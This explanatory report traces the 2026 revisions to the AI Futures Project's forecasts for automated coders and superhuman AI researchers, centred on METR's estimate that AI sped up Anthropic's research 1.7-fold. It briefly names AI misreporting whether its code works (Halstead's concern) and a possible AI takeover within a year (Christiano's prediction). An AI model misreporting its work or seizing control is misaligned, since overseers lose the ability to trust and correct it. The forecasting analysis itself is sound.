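These reports compared forecasts from different people and of different kinds. The early 2030s fit Lifland's median for AC, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. By launch day, 2027 was only the most likely year, and the authors' medians were later, as Astral Codex Ten had told readers. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's 2032 gives a delay of five years, but Lifland's own forecasts moved later by about two.

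Antena 3 did include most of the correction further down in its article, which describes 2027 as a "most likely" estimate and quotes a post by Kokotajlo. He wrote that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 at publication and had since moved a bit later.

Marcus also claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. This was roughly fair that winter, when Kokotajlo's forecast gave AC even odds of arriving by late 2029, which implied worse than even odds for AGI. But Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2028 to late 2029, and by April he had moved it most of the way back.

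Some of this confusion comes from the scenario's format. Lifland told AXRP that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, but that working through the details is still valuable because it produces specific hypotheses. A story also has to give a date, which readers will remember better than a probability distribution on another page.

### April 2026: faster coding agents

In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his AC median forward by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project said the main reason this time was faster progress in coding agents.

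Most of the change came from two inputs to the model. Both forecasters had estimated that time horizons double every 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows which input mattered more. It assumes that AI could do one-hour tasks 80% of the time in early 2026, and leaves out both AI's help with research and any tendency for doublings to get easier.

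| Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings to AC | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years, 5.5 months per doubling | 12.6 | 69 |
| Three working years, 4 months per doubling | 12.6 | 50 |
| One working year, 4 months per doubling | 11.0 | 44 |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by another 6. The full model's dates are earlier and moved less, but the doubling time probably accounts for most of that shift too. It also explains the shift in Lifland's forecast. His requirement of 125 working years is about 18 doublings from one hour, so shortening each doubling by a month brings his date forward by about a year and a half.

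The shorter doubling time was only partly a response to new AI models. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, which is evidence of real progress. But METR had also released a new version of its time-horizon measurements with a steeper trend, and the forecasters had reanalysed the older data points. Such changes in measurement and analysis can move a forecast even when AI capabilities grow at the same rate as before.

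Another reason was that Claude Code was earning at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to some researchers it respected at AI companies, who kept predicting that automated AI research would come even sooner than the group thought. It argued that if nobody at those companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This argument is reasonable but limited, because people tend to be optimistic about projects they have chosen to work on.

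### August 2026: new methods, similar dates

The August revision was smaller, moving Kokotajlo's AC median about seven months earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland's about five months earlier, to January 2030. The group described its dates as only slightly earlier than in April, although it had just added its coding-uplift and revenue methods.

Kokotajlo was struck that both new methods gave nearly the same answer as the time-horizon method. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what they would imply. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged that forecasters might still have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs. Lifland had also seen the output of the simplified uplift calculation before he chose his uplift inputs. The agreement therefore gives some reassurance that no single method is badly off, but much less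 than three independent measurements would.

Lifland forecast later dates than the model gave, again to allow for unknown mistakes. He made a smaller allowance than in 2025 because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress a little, which the model doesn't represent separately.

Halstead had reasons to move his dates both earlier and later. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that human-level coding was near too. But he also thought AI's poor judgement and unreliable intentions might become the main obstacle to an AC. If an AI can write any program but might misreport whether it works, people still have to check the result. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to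 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

Very little of the August change reflects new evidence about the speed of progress, apart from the uplift and revenue figures used in the new methods. Some of it may come from the new definition. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a government slowdown would get earlier dates by leaving it out, even if their view of the technology stayed the same. Some forecasters had already been leaving it out, so the clarification didn't affect their dates.

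### November 2026: how a doubling became 1.7

The November revision was the largest and fastest, with Lifland's SAR median moving from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. The authors published the forecast five days after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They warned that they had written it quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

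Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which could mean either of two things:

- AI contributes 80% of the extra speed. The research speed-up is then 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, or 1.72 if the calculation starts from METR's measured figure of 1.9.
- AI and the other causes multiply, and AI accounts for 80% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. The research speed-up is then 2^0.8 = 1.74, or 1.67 starting from 1.9.

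Three of these four results round to 1.7, so the formula hardly matters. The inputs matter much more. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), mentions that METR's 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution would be between 1.08 and about 2.5. Outsiders can check even less of the evidence for the 80%.

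If the 1.7 figure is right, the effect is very large. Under the square-root rule that Cotra uses, staff would have to be nearly six times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI made them only 1.7 times as productive, overall progress would be about 15% faster.

#### Five months ahead of what?

To compare this with the scenario, the group used its current model to reproduce AI 2027's approximate course. According to 凤凰网, the reproduction reaches a research speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027. Anthropic apparently reached that speed-up by early November 2026, hence the five-month lead.

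The numbers in the story give Anthropic a smaller lead of about two months. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 around New Year.

The reproduction probably gives a later date because the current model requires a company to train a new AI before a better algorithm improves its capabilities. Halving the algorithmic speed-up leaves out this wait. The three-month difference comes from how one translates the scenario, so no new measurement of Anthropic could resolve it.

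#### Why 1.7 surprised the model

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. His was the most aggressive of the group's models.

His inputs roughly explain why the chance was so low. He thought AI made coding twice as fast in August and that the amount above 1 would double every five months, which implies a coding uplift of about 2.5 in November. Even if everything else researchers do had sped up just as much, the square-root rule would give a research speed-up of only 1.3. On the same inputs, coding uplift would not reach nearly six, the level needed for a research speed-up of 1.7, until July 2027, eight months later than METR's estimate implies.

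So either AI was much more useful than Kokotajlo thought, or METR's estimate is too high. Even someone who trusted the model completely should have thought it more likely that the estimate was too high, unless METR's evidence was very strong. Suppose the chance of a speed-up this large was 4% before the report, and METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. The chance would then rise to only 29%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real.

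There are two good reasons to go further than that. First, the forecasters didn't trust the model completely, so their own starting probability was presumably higher than 4%. Second, METR had unusually detailed access to the company, and according to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so its result is less likely to come from wishful analysis.

Lifland and colleagues considered both bad parameter values and missing mechanisms as explanations for what had gone wrong in the model. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Until they do, it is hard to know how far to trust the same model's later dates.

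### From 1.7 to a date for the superhuman researcher

The November post uses several methods to forecast SAR.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a research speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
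| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-driven takeoff | some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their labour uplift | mid-2028 |

#### Straight lines

The research-taste method gives 2027 even without assuming that progress will speed up any further, because the recent pace is so much higher than the old one. Suppose SAR is 20 points away on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. At the old rate of about 15 points a year, it would take 16 months and arrive in March 2028. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, it would take a little over eight months and arrive in July 2027. The actual distance is a guess, and the median moves from July to September when the forecasters account for their uncertainty about such inputs.

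Extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures also gives a 2027 date, even without further acceleration. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar extrapolation, which thezvi quotes. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of the year. The last few percent could take much longer than the trend suggests, because companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

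The latest date comes from staff surveys. Reported labour uplift was 4 in April and 12 in October. If it kept growing exponentially at that rate, it would reach around 500 by mid-2028, though it's unclear what such a number would mean to the person filling in the survey. The forecasters think the date could be too late, because the method leaves out how automation speeds up progress and because uplift may grow faster than exponentially. It could also be too early, because staff may exaggerate.

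Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone is enough to keep AI progress accelerating. The model can't show whether that condition holds, so people who doubt it have no reason to accept the date.

#### Filtering the model

The February date comes from running the August model many times and discarding every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs reach SAR sooner than the straight-line method predicts, for two reasons. The AI in them usually starts with better research taste, since in the median case it already matches a median researcher by September 2026. It also speeds up its own development further.

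The weakness of this approach is that, with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs would pass the filter. In these runs, several inputs happened to be extreme at once, and the combination that produced a fast 2026 also tends to produce a very fast 2027. If the real cause of the acceleration is something the model leaves out, these runs match November 2026 for the wrong reason and are little help in predicting what comes next.

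The forecasters also tried a stricter filter, which required AI to be speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026 as well as by 1.7 times in November. This made SAR later, because in a typical run that passed the first filter, the speed-up had grown even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose SAR arrives when the research speed-up reaches 6 and the part that AI adds grows exponentially.

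| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of the added part | Speed-up reaches 6 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | August 2027 |

More AI help in May means less of the increase happened after May, so the trend is less steep. The May figures therefore matter almost as much as the November figures, but they are harder to get because METR wasn't yet working inside the company.

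#### How much the agreement is worth

Most of the methods point to the second half of 2027, but they share much of their evidence. The research-taste method and the filtered model both rely on Anthropic's recent acceleration, and the labour-uplift method and one version of the index method both rely on reports from the company's staff. If Anthropic's progress slows or turns out to be unusual, most of the dates will be wrong.

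February 2027 is the least convincing date because few simulations support it. July to December 2027 is easier to defend because the methods that give those dates mostly extend measured trends and don't need further acceleration. In AI 2027, an SAR arrives in August 2027, but it has to be much faster and more numerous than the current definition requires. A company could therefore have an SAR by the current definition in August 2027 and still be somewhat behind OpenBrain.

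### What others made of the new dates

*Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Its author would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built anything close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than as a serious possibility.

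He also thinks the forecasters should have changed their dates much earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated its speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. If he's right, some of the three-year jump in Lifland's median was overdue, and AI progress changed less abruptly that autumn than the forecasts did. But companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate its effects, so it made sense to wait for an outside check before fully believing them.

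The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached more alarming conclusions than many. In a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel after METR's report, he predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Naam objects to the evidence that such forecasts rely on. In his analysis of how AI companies use their own models, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was expected, because an expert can be up to ten times as fast as the people whose times METR uses for its tasks. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a factor of 3.3 unexplained for OpenAI, or about 1.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would delay a forecast by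 seven months if the gap stayed the same.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a bigger problem for the November dates. The research-taste method assumes that rising test scores translate into better research judgement at a steady rate. If performance on messy work improves more slowly than test scores, the forecast date for SAR will keep moving later. The early results on research taste don't settle whether this is happening, because that test also uses tasks with verifiable answers.

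He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. METR was confident that training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public report. If AI caused 40% of a doubling instead of 80%, research would speed up by a factor of 1.4. AI 2027 describes about the same speed-up for late 2026, so Anthropic would be on the scenario's schedule rather than ahead of it.

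The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, yet its authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to make an SAR share human goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. If companies pause, a missed 2027 date won't by itself show the forecast was wrong.
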